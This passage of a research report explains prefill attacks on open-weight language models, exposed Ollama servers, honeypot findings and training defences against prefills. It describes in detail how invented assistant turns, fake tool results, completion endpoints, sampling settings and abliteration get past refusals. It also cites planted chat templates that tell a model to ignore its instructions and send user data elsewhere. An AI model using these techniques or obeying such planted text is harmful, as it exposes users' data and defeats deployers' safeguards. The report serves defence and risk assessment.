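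If the browser keeps the conversation history, the user can also edit it, although deployers tend to treat it as a record of what happened. The user can delete a refusal, add an answer in which the model agreed to drop a rule, or insert the result of a tool call that never ran, such as one showing that the customer passed an identity check.

Do tested 14 prefill variants and found that most successes came from those that gave the model a persona and included an invented earlier reply in which it agreed. Those variants also ended with a prefill, so the tests do not isolate the effect of the invented reply.

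If the message list can end with an assistant message, the model continues from that text instead of generating its own opening. According to Do, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, a runtime from Hugging Face, accept such a message by default and leave it to the administrator to reject it. In the same tests, between 0.7% and 3.3% of the 420 attempts on each of the three self-hosted models succeeded.

These rates are far below those in the FAR.AI study, partly because each attempt counts separately, including those with variants that hardly ever worked. The TrendAI tests also had different goals, which were to obtain malicious code and the system prompt itself. On one of the self-hosted models, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, every success was a leaked system prompt.

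If an application forwards sampling settings, users can choose a different temperature from the one the deployer tested. Depending on the runtime, they may also be able to ban the words a refusal would need or impose a format that has no room for a refusal. The deployer's test results then apply only to settings that an attacker has no reason to use. Users can also raise the length limit, so a single user can keep the machine busy with very long answers.

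The chat template is supposed to keep a user's words inside the user's turn. Many runtimes also offer a completion endpoint, which continues a single text without applying a template. A user who can reach this endpoint can write the markers between messages and so create any system prompt, conversation history or opening for the model's answer. The application can't prevent this by checking the role of each message it handles.

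Some servers let users change the model that answers other people. Ollama's interface lets users download, create and delete models without logging in. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), a post on the blog Insecure Stack, reports a test that confirmed this by deleting a model on the researcher's own server without credentials. An outsider could also create a model with their own system prompt and give it the name of a model that the application already uses. The application's users may then get answers shaped by that prompt.

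### A support assistant with access to customer records

Suppose an energy supplier runs a support assistant on an open-weight model on its own server. In the system prompt, the supplier tells the model to discuss only energy bills, look up only the logged-in customer's account, and never offer more than £50 in credit. The model can call one tool that returns a customer's record when given an account number and another that adds credit to an account. Both tools use the supplier's database login, which covers all 200,000 customers. The browser sends the message list, and the server forwards it unchanged.

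In the firm's tests, the assistant declines to discuss other people's accounts. Then a customer edits a request, removing the system prompt and adding the start of a reply in which the assistant agrees to check a neighbour's account. The model continues the reply by calling the lookup tool. The tool accepts any account number, so it returns the neighbour's address and payment history.

The firm had used an instruction to the model as its only barrier between customers. To put this more exactly, let T be the set of records that the tool's login can read, and A(u) the set that customer u is entitled to see. Without a further check, the customer can reach any record in T that they can get the model to request. If the server instead takes the customer's identity from the login session, and the tool rejects requests for any other account, the customer can reach only

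T ∩ A(u),

the records that belong to both sets. In this example, that reduces the exposed records from 200,000 to one. The check works whatever the model writes, so it holds against a prefill, a replaced system prompt and even a model with no safety training.

The check does much less if the user is a support employee who may open every account, because A(u) then equals T. The firm would have to limit what each employee can see, or how many records they can open in a day.

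Proper access control prevents some of the possible failures in this example completely and others hardly at all.

| What happens | Kind of failure | Effect of access control |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reads a neighbour's record | Misuse of a tool | Prevents it |
| The customer adds £500 to their own account | Misuse of a tool | Prevents it, if the billing system enforces the £50 limit |
| The assistant promises a £500 credit in writing | Breach of a business rule | Blocks the payment but not the promise |
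| The assistant reveals its system prompt | Breach of a business rule | Does not prevent it |
| The assistant explains how to commit a crime | Harmful text | Only limits who can ask |

A false promise can cause trouble for the firm even without a payment. The customer can show a transcript in which the firm's assistant makes the offer. If the firm saved the browser's version of the conversation, its own records will also contain the invented messages, and it may struggle to show that the customer wrote them.

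System prompts leak fairly easily. In one of the TrendAI tests, a model repeated its system prompt word for word, then made up a detailed internal configuration. So a leaked prompt can be partly false, but a firm should still expect users to learn what its prompt contains.

To prevent harmful text, the firm depends on the model's refusals and any filters it has installed. If the firm keeps logs, a login helps it trace a request to an account. The customer could have run the same model at home, but here the firm pays for the computing and the text appears under the firm's name.

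Real systems have lacked the access control that this firm needed. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), by the security company Intruder, describes more than 90 chatbot and agent systems open to the internet, in sectors including government and finance. Visitors could see and change the workflows that connected the models to other software.

One of the exposed platforms revealed the whole design of a company's chatbot and a list of its stored credentials. The platform hid the passwords, but a visitor could still have used the connected tools to take data. Intruder's researchers conclude that access to a bot often gives access to everything connected to it. These platforms had no login, so a visitor did not need to get past a refusal.

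### How many servers are open to anyone

Anyone who finds an unprotected server gets every control. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. However, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official Docker image listens on all network interfaces under the standard instructions, and that many tutorials tell readers to open Ollama to remote access. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach the port can use the model unless the owner adds a firewall or other access control.

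SentinelLABS and Censys published the largest count in January 2026. Their scan found 175,108 servers, 13% of which produced nearly 76% of the observations. These persistent servers probably matter most, because an intruder can come back to them. About 5,000 servers combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%.

SentinelLABS consider open access combined with tools the most severe risk they found. Just over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, but this shows only that a model on the server can write a tool call. Ollama normally sends that call back to whoever made the request, and another program has to carry it out. So a stranger who connects directly to the server cannot assume that its owner has attached any tools.

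The same caution applies to private documents. SentinelLABS warn that a stranger could ask a connected model to summarise internal plans or list configuration files. They infer that some servers support document search because those servers hold both a chat model and an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. This is a reasonable guess, but the documents may be in a separate application that can't be reached through the open port.

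At least 201 servers have "uncensored" system prompts. A visitor to one of them might get harmful text just by asking, though a system prompt alone does not prevent every refusal.

Other researchers have published very different totals. Xu and colleagues probed Ollama's default port across the public IPv4 internet every day for a year. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a one-day snapshot. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) and the Insecure Stack post both used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The newest count, from the security company Rapid7, appears in Cornelißen's German article *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

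| Source | Period | What the number covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan listings | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day, likely decoys removed | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every server seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Every address seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Same period | Average on a single day | 13,254 |
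| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan listings | Over 25,000 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

Long scans produce high totals because servers come and go. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4% of the addresses on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. They counted addresses, so a server that changed its address would appear more than once. The daily average is a better guide to how many servers a stranger could reach at a given moment.

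That average has errors in both directions. Some apparent servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. Censys first found 21,100 servers and discarded about half because each ran an implausible number of other services. But more than a quarter of the servers in its data used a port other than the default, and a scan of only the default port misses those.

The differences in method also make growth hard to measure. The Insecure Stack post reports a 22-fold increase in about seven months by comparing its own figure with Cisco's. Its author accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole rise. But Censys found nine times as many servers as Cisco in the same month, so Cisco's figure was probably far too low. The daily count in the year-long study rose by 53% between the first and last days.

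Few owners seem to maintain these servers. Xu and colleagues looked at five security fixes for Ollama and tracked the servers that still ran an older version. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of these servers had been upgraded at the same address.

Ollama accounts for only part of the exposure. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, only 2% of which had a login at the web level.

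None of these figures measures prefill attacks. The SentinelLABS scan recorded which servers were reachable and what they offered. Xu and colleagues read only model lists and version numbers and sent no prompts. Censys sent two harmless questions, about the model's purpose and its prompt, to the 10,600 servers it found, and about 1,500 answered at least one. That is the closest any of these counts comes to showing how many servers would let a stranger talk to a model, and it may be too low if slow servers failed to answer in time.

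### What outsiders do with open servers

Outsiders have found many of the open servers. In its November 2026 scan, Rapid7 checked the list of models on each of 7,675 servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers had model names that Rapid7 recognised as markers, some of which contained the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a numerical address instead of a named site. The markers look like the work of automated programs that test which servers accept changes, and they do not show what anyone then asked the models.

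*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a honeypot study, provides the best evidence of what visitors try. The researchers ran four decoy servers that imitated Ollama for 84 days, from late June to September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Germany and two were on a university network. No model ran behind the decoys, which gave ready-made answers or followed simple rules.

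The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Nearly four in five were only for information, such as the software version or the list of models. About 56,000 contained text for the model to process, and more than half of those were arithmetic questions. Elzer and colleagues think such simple questions were used to check whether a server worked and which model it ran.

A few visitors used the controls described in this section. The researchers recorded 172 system prompts that told the model to pretend to be another, highly capable model. Some visitors supplied tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping that the server would run them. One campaign tried to create models with altered chat templates. One template added text to every user's message, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. Another 27 requests were attempts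 to plant prompts that would make a model ask its users for Bitcoin.

Only 19 prompts openly sought harmful content, such as instructions for making illegal drugs. But visitors also made 501 requests to download abliterated models, whose weights have been edited to remove most refusals. Anyone who can install such a model on someone else's server has little need for a prefill to get around refusals.

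Much of the documented misuse is theft of computing power. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that sent out one easy question, how many states the United States has, about 27,000 times. Didier Stevens, an incident handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks they were looking for open models mainly to use them. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, thinks the resulting list would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

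The security company Pillar Security investigated a group that scanned for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). The buyers' requests would reach the servers with no provider watching for abuse. The reported findings do not describe what the buyers asked for.

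The scans, honeypot records and incident reports published up to November 2026 contain no case of someone using a prefill or changed sampling settings against a real deployment. The TrendAI results come from a vendor's own tests. Intruder's researchers say people already abuse company chatbots to get free access to capable models, but they name no incident and do not explain how the abuse works.

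This absence is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Scanners do not capture other people's requests, and many deployers keep no logs. Others may save only the text of each question and answer, which would not show who wrote the first words of the answer.

The honeypots also imitated bare servers, where an intruder can replace the whole model. A prefill is more useful in an application like the energy supplier's, where the customer can send messages but cannot install anything. None of these studies has measured how many applications forward message lists unchecked, or how often users exploit this. Elzer and colleagues published an anonymised record of the requests their honeypots received, so other researchers could at least search it for lists that end with an assistant message and for unusual sampling settings.

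## Does prefilling add risk if the owner can change the weights anyway?

Prefilling adds fairly little risk when a model's owner wants harmful output, because the owner can already edit the weights to remove refusals or download a copy that someone else has edited. It adds much more risk when people can send requests to a model but cannot edit it. The resulting harm depends on what the model can do and what the person could have done without it.

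### Removing refusals from the weights

Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. In a 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers in their tests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The fine-tuning updates changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens, where safety training had also had the most effect. Fine-tuning therefore exploits much the same weakness as prefilling, because it makes the model more likely to produce the kind of harmful opening that a prefill supplies.

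An owner may not need to train anything. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that abliteration, a weight edit that removes most refusals, takes few resources, that many abliterated copies are available on Hugging Face, and that newer models do not uniformly resist it. One person can make the edit and share the result with everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single maliciously fine-tuned model can likewise spread to a large number of users.

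The owner's ability to change the weights is a strong argument that prefilling hardly matters to them. A copy with edited weights answers harmful requests directly, in any application, without anyone writing an opening for each answer. Removing prefilling from every runtime would only inconvenience a malicious owner.

Official guidance on testing reflects this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends including malicious fine-tuning in worst-case assessments of open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used only prompts to test the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because abliteration and other methods can remove refusals.

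Editing the weights does have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft from July 2026, compared abliterated models with their originals on a task of betting on rises and falls. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The edit also lowered Gemma's stated confidence in its answers and raised Qwen's. These changes matter to someone who wants an agent to make decisions, but probably much less to someone who wants a set of instructions.

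### What a prefill offers that an edit does not

Prefilling works as soon as a developer releases a model, before anyone has produced an edited copy. It needs no training and, according to Struppek and colleagues, very little code.

The largest models are also hard to change. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier. Prefilling removes the need to fine-tune. If a hosting company runs the model and accepts prefills, the attacker doesn't need the hardware either.

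A prefill also leaves the weights unchanged. An organisation that compares its model file with the developer's original would notice an edited copy, but not the use of prefills. Download sites can remove edited models, but this does not prevent prefilling, which works with the original model.

Prefilling differs from changing the weights mainly in who can do it. Fine-tuning and abliteration require access to the weights, while prefilling requires only a server that accepts the request. An end user of a badly built application, or a stranger who finds an open server, may be able to write the start of an answer even if they can't edit the model.

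Prefilling would matter more to owners too if developers learned to make refusals survive changes to the weights, because it would then be one of the easier ways left to bypass refusals.

### How prefills compare with edited copies

The gain from prefilling depends on the best method a person already has. Let s(a) be the success rate of method a, and let A be the set of methods available to the person without prefilling. The gain is then

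max(0, s(prefill) − maxₐ s(a)), with a ranging over A.

Struppek and colleagues sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated copies of three models and compared the results with those of their prefill attacks on the originals. The last two columns of the table show the formula applied to these results.

| Model | Plain requests, 115 tries | Abliterated copy, 5 tries | Any prefill, 115 tries | Gain over plain requests | Gain over abliterated copy |
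|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning stage skipped | 29.6% | 98.3% | 100% | 70.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 89.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 74.8 points | None |

Prefilling adds almost nothing for someone who has an abliterated copy, but it adds at least 70 points on every model for someone who can only send plain requests. The 70-point figure is somewhat too high as a measure of real risk, because that person could also try jailbreak prompts, which the table leaves out.

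The abliterated copies also needed far fewer tries. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, five tries with the abliterated copy succeeded on 78.2% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best single prefill strategy. The difference was much smaller on the other two models, where the best strategy succeeded on roughly 90%. These comparisons assume that one success in five runs counted as success on a request for the abliterated copies, as it did for the prefills.

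Whether prefilling or abliteration gave better answers depended on the model. For each request, the researchers took the highest-scoring answer from each method, favouring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 compare the two for clarity, completeness and depth. They ran each comparison in both orders in case GPT-5.2 had a bias towards the first answer. For gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer higher in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next, it rated the abliterated copy's answer higher in 85.8% of cases for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. Prefills written for the Thinking version raised prefilling's share of wins to 28.5%.

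So an owner of gpt-oss-120b might have a reason to prefer prefilling, perhaps because abliteration damaged that model more. But the evidence is weak, partly because a single model did all the judging. A long, detailed answer can also win on completeness and depth while containing serious mistakes. That is a real possibility here, given how much accuracy gpt-oss-120b lost without its reasoning stage. Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

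### How capable are open-weight models?

A higher success rate does not translate directly into harm. As a rough guide,

added harm = number of attempts × gain in success rate × extra harm per successful answer.

The last factor is close to zero if the model's answer is useless or the person could easily have found the information elsewhere. It grows as open-weight models become more capable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

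Benchmarks that developers know in advance may overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in its own software test, CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,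 which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

AISI regard the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. They warn that their result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened.

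A model a few months behind the leading ones can still do damage. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

However, refusals do little to prevent this kind of work, so a prefill has little to overcome. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit development tasks CAISI gave it, although it did refuse most openly malicious cyber requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused AISI's requests only occasionally, and AISI got past those refusals by retrying a few times.

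Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, shows the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it still outperformed GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive cyber tasks without objecting. Prefilling matters more for requests that models usually refuse, such as the chemical and biological ones that dominate ClearHarm.

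### Do the answers help people do harm?

The best evidence on biology suggests that access to a model that doesn't refuse does not easily make a novice competent in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

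Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Based on these data, models might slightly reduce the chance of success, have no effect on it or more than double it.

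Participants who had the models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A prefill would not have fixed these errors, since it adds no knowledge or practical skill.

The effect was much larger in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models did better on every benchmark except a long-form one on virology, where those without models scored slightly higher. Models seem to help people answer difficult questions much more than they help them carry out the work.

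Both studies compare people who have a model with people who have the internet, which is the right comparison for measuring added harm. Success rates on harmful requests lack this baseline. Many ClearHarm requests ask for general information, some of which a determined person could probably find elsewhere.

The laboratory trial is also becoming dated, because participants used models from the summer of 2025, which open-weight models have since caught up with. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3 and GPT-5, which came out during the trial, scores 150.0, although the margins of error overlap. A similar trial with current models could find a larger effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out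 that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

We also can't infer much about cyberattacks from results in biology, because a model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself and the attacker doesn't need laboratory skills. Open-weight models are more clearly useful to an attacker in cyber work, but there these models often comply without prefilling. Prefilling therefore currently makes the most difference to requests whose practical value to a novice is doubtful. That could change if developers trained their models to refuse more cyber tasks.

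### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights argue that the control that makes prefilling possible also has large benefits. AISI note that organisations can run these models privately, without sending data to a provider, and adapt them to particular tasks. The provider cannot later change or withdraw a model that people depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights. Much of the evidence on prefilling comes from researchers who ran open-weight models on their own machines.

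Tse and colleagues add that people can use open-weight models without a reliable internet connection and adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which releases open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The framework still describes release as irreversible and recommends more cautious risk thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

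Open-weight models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem right, but for different defenders, since Hugging Face has the staff to put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals don't.

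How the benefits of open-weight models compare with their risks remains unsettled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk these models add compared with closed ones. Prefilling is only a small part of that question. Someone who opposes releasing a dangerous model would still oppose it if the model resisted every prefill, because an owner could edit the weights. Most of the benefits described by defenders of open weights do not require a deployer to let end users prefill answers.

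### How the answer changes across the three cases

When the deployer wants harmful output, prefilling mainly saves time and effort. It matters most just after a release, for models too large for most people to edit, and for people who do not know where to find an edited copy or would not trust one. A developer deciding whether to release a model should assume that its refusals will fail even if it resists prefills, and should base the decision on what the model could help people do.

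When an honest deployer accidentally gives the controls to end users, they still can't change the weights, so prefilling can be their most effective attack. If they only want harmful text, the added harm may be small, because they could run a similar open-weight model at home. The added harm is larger if the application's model is too big to run at home, has tools, or was fine-tuned on the firm's confidential documents, because no public copy offers the same access or knowledge. Fine-tuning may also leave the firm's model less resistant to attacks than the original was in published tests, since Tse and colleagues warn that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

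When an outsider reaches an unprotected server, how much risk prefilling adds depends on what the server allows. The outsider can install an abliterated model on an open Ollama server, which makes prefilling largely unnecessary. If the server only answers requests, a prefill may be the strongest control they have. Either way, they can also use someone else's hardware, perhaps to run a model they could not run on their own.

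## Can a model be trained to refuse after its answer has been started for it?

A model can be trained to refuse after its answer has been started for it, at least against the openings that researchers have tried so far. On Llama-3-8B, one kind of training cut the success rate of a standard prefill attack from 86.8% to 3.0%. Researchers have much less evidence about prefills that an attacker writes with the defence in mind, and an owner can switch off most defences or remove them by editing the weights.

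A defence may resist a ready-made prefill, resist a prefill tailored to that defence, or survive changes to the weights, and it can do any one of these without the others. An honest deployer mainly needs resistance to both kinds of prefill, since end users can't normally edit the model. Only a defence that survives changes to the weights would hold back a malicious owner.

### Recovery examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues also proposed training models on recovery examples as a remedy for shallow safety alignment. Each example contains a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal, a sequence that ordinary training data lacks.

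Let x be a harmful request, h₁, …, hₖ the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r a refusal. Let x′ be a harmless request and y′ the original model's answer to it. The training minimises

α E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is the average over the training examples. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful beginning. The second keeps its answers to harmless requests close to what they were. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half the cases k was 0, so the model also practised refusing from the first word, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100.

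They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in this way with 256 harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates before and after, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Attack on HEx-PHI requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
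| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training reduced general usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Other researchers have since confirmed the result for short prefills. Xie and colleagues applied recovery training to four models, after which prefills succeeded between 0.2% and 3.0% of the time. Training on the same data without the harmful beginnings left the success rate at 82.7% for Llama-3-8B and raised it from 30.1% to 64.5% for Llama-2-7B. Adding refusals that lack these beginnings to the training data can therefore make a model more vulnerable to prefills.

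Models refuse less often when the prefill is longer. Zhang and colleagues gave a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, five times the longest prefill in Qi and colleagues' training. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while ordinary Gemma-2-9B almost never refused at that length. The average across the recovery-trained models Zhang and colleagues tested was about 40%.

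In a related method called backtracking, the model learns to produce a special token that means its answer so far should be discarded and restarted. This works only if the runtime allows the token, and anyone who controls the sampling settings can ban it.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Xie and colleagues combined recovery examples with a second kind of pressure, in a method they call DeepRefusal. It uses the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. If h is the model's internal activity at one layer and token, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replace h with

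h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

This subtracts only the part of h that lies along the refusal direction. Training applies this subtraction in a random half of the layers and, within those, at a random half of the token positions, so the model has to learn to refuse using other internal activity.

On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 86.8% to 0.4%, and of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 92.5% to 0.2%. When the researchers trained the model without the recovery examples, removing the direction still failed, but prefill attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. The two parts of the training therefore protect against different attacks.

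Safety training without prefilled examples can give some protection against prefilled answers, but a developer can't count on it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreak prompts that uses no such examples. Averaged over five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B.

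With the full DeepRefusal method, Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 28.5% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 20.0% after recovery training alone. The rate rose to 49.5% when training removed the direction at every layer and token. The model's scores on knowledge and school mathematics changed little, but its score on MT-bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

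### Circuit breakers and a wider comparison

Circuit breakers, a defence from 2024, train a model to divert its internal activity when it starts to represent harmful content. Xie and colleagues found that prefill attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, but they note that such models tend to produce gibberish instead of a clear refusal.

In *INSEP*, a J.P. Morgan study, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on another model. They retrained six published defences on each of eight models, using the settings the defences' developers recommend, and tested them against a prefill and four ways of editing refusals out of the weights. They also tested their own method, INSEP, which includes recovery examples too and makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction so that an attacker can't easily locate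 that direction.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm scores, from 0 to 1, come from a classifier that rates how far the model complied. Heretic is a public program that searches for the most effective weight edit. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing without its refusal direction.

| Defence | Harm: prefill | Harm: refusal direction removed | Harm: Heretic | Coherent answers |
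|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.801 | 0.847 | 99.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.098 | 0.797 | 0.909 | 99.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.002 | 0.608 | 0.862 | 86.5% |
| ReFAT | 0.528 | 0.734 | 0.847 | 98.7% |
| ART | 0.302 | 0.160 | 0.598 | 97.8% |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.171 | 100% |

Circuit breakers made almost no difference to this model. Their settings may be largely the reason, because a search for better settings raised the defence's overall score from 0.459 to 0.763. That score combines low harm, answer quality and retained knowledge. A deployer who applies a published defence to a new model should therefore retest the defence on that model.

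The model was about five times as vulnerable to the prefill with ReFAT as with no defence, and ART tripled the harm score. Neither defence includes recovery examples, so these results fit what Xie and colleagues found when they left those examples out.

The prefill test was easy because it used a general offer of help, which the FAR.AI study found to be a weak kind of opening. Even the undefended model scored only 0.101. INSEP was also the only one of the seven defences trained on compliant openings of this sort.

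A low harm score can also come from a model that no longer works properly. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3.2-1B had an average harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore measured coherence and false refusals, which many earlier comparisons had not done.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, checks the answer while the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. It uses the tokens in the chat template that open the assistant turn, which they call safety tokens. The model's internal activity at these tokens clearly indicates whether the text so far is harmful.

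At regular intervals, the runtime makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the safety tokens to the end of the unfinished answer in that copy. In the simpler version of the method, called rethinking, the model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the runtime stops the real answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, the runtime discards the copy and continues the real answer.

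The other version uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one token and layer. If h is the hidden state at a safety token, the probe estimates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The runtime stops the answer if this probability is too high.

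Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of the answer. On conversations held back from training, the probes classified over 99.5% of readings correctly. Probes that read the last generated token did clearly worse. Harmful and harmless cases also overlapped a good deal immediately after the request, but became easier to separate as the answer went on.

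With the probe, the refusal rate stayed close to 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. On Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefills, the probe caught at least 99.7% of cases, compared with 79% to 94% for rethinking. Rethinking also did poorly on a small DeepSeek model, although the probe still worked. Apparently, that model's hidden states contain the signal even when the model doesn't act on it.

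Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. A separate guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. The user may still see a few harmful tokens before a check stops the answer.

The runtime performs the checks, so an honest deployer can use them against users who prefill answers. The checks can't stop an owner, who can run the same weights without them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for servers under an operator's control.

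### A second look at false refusals

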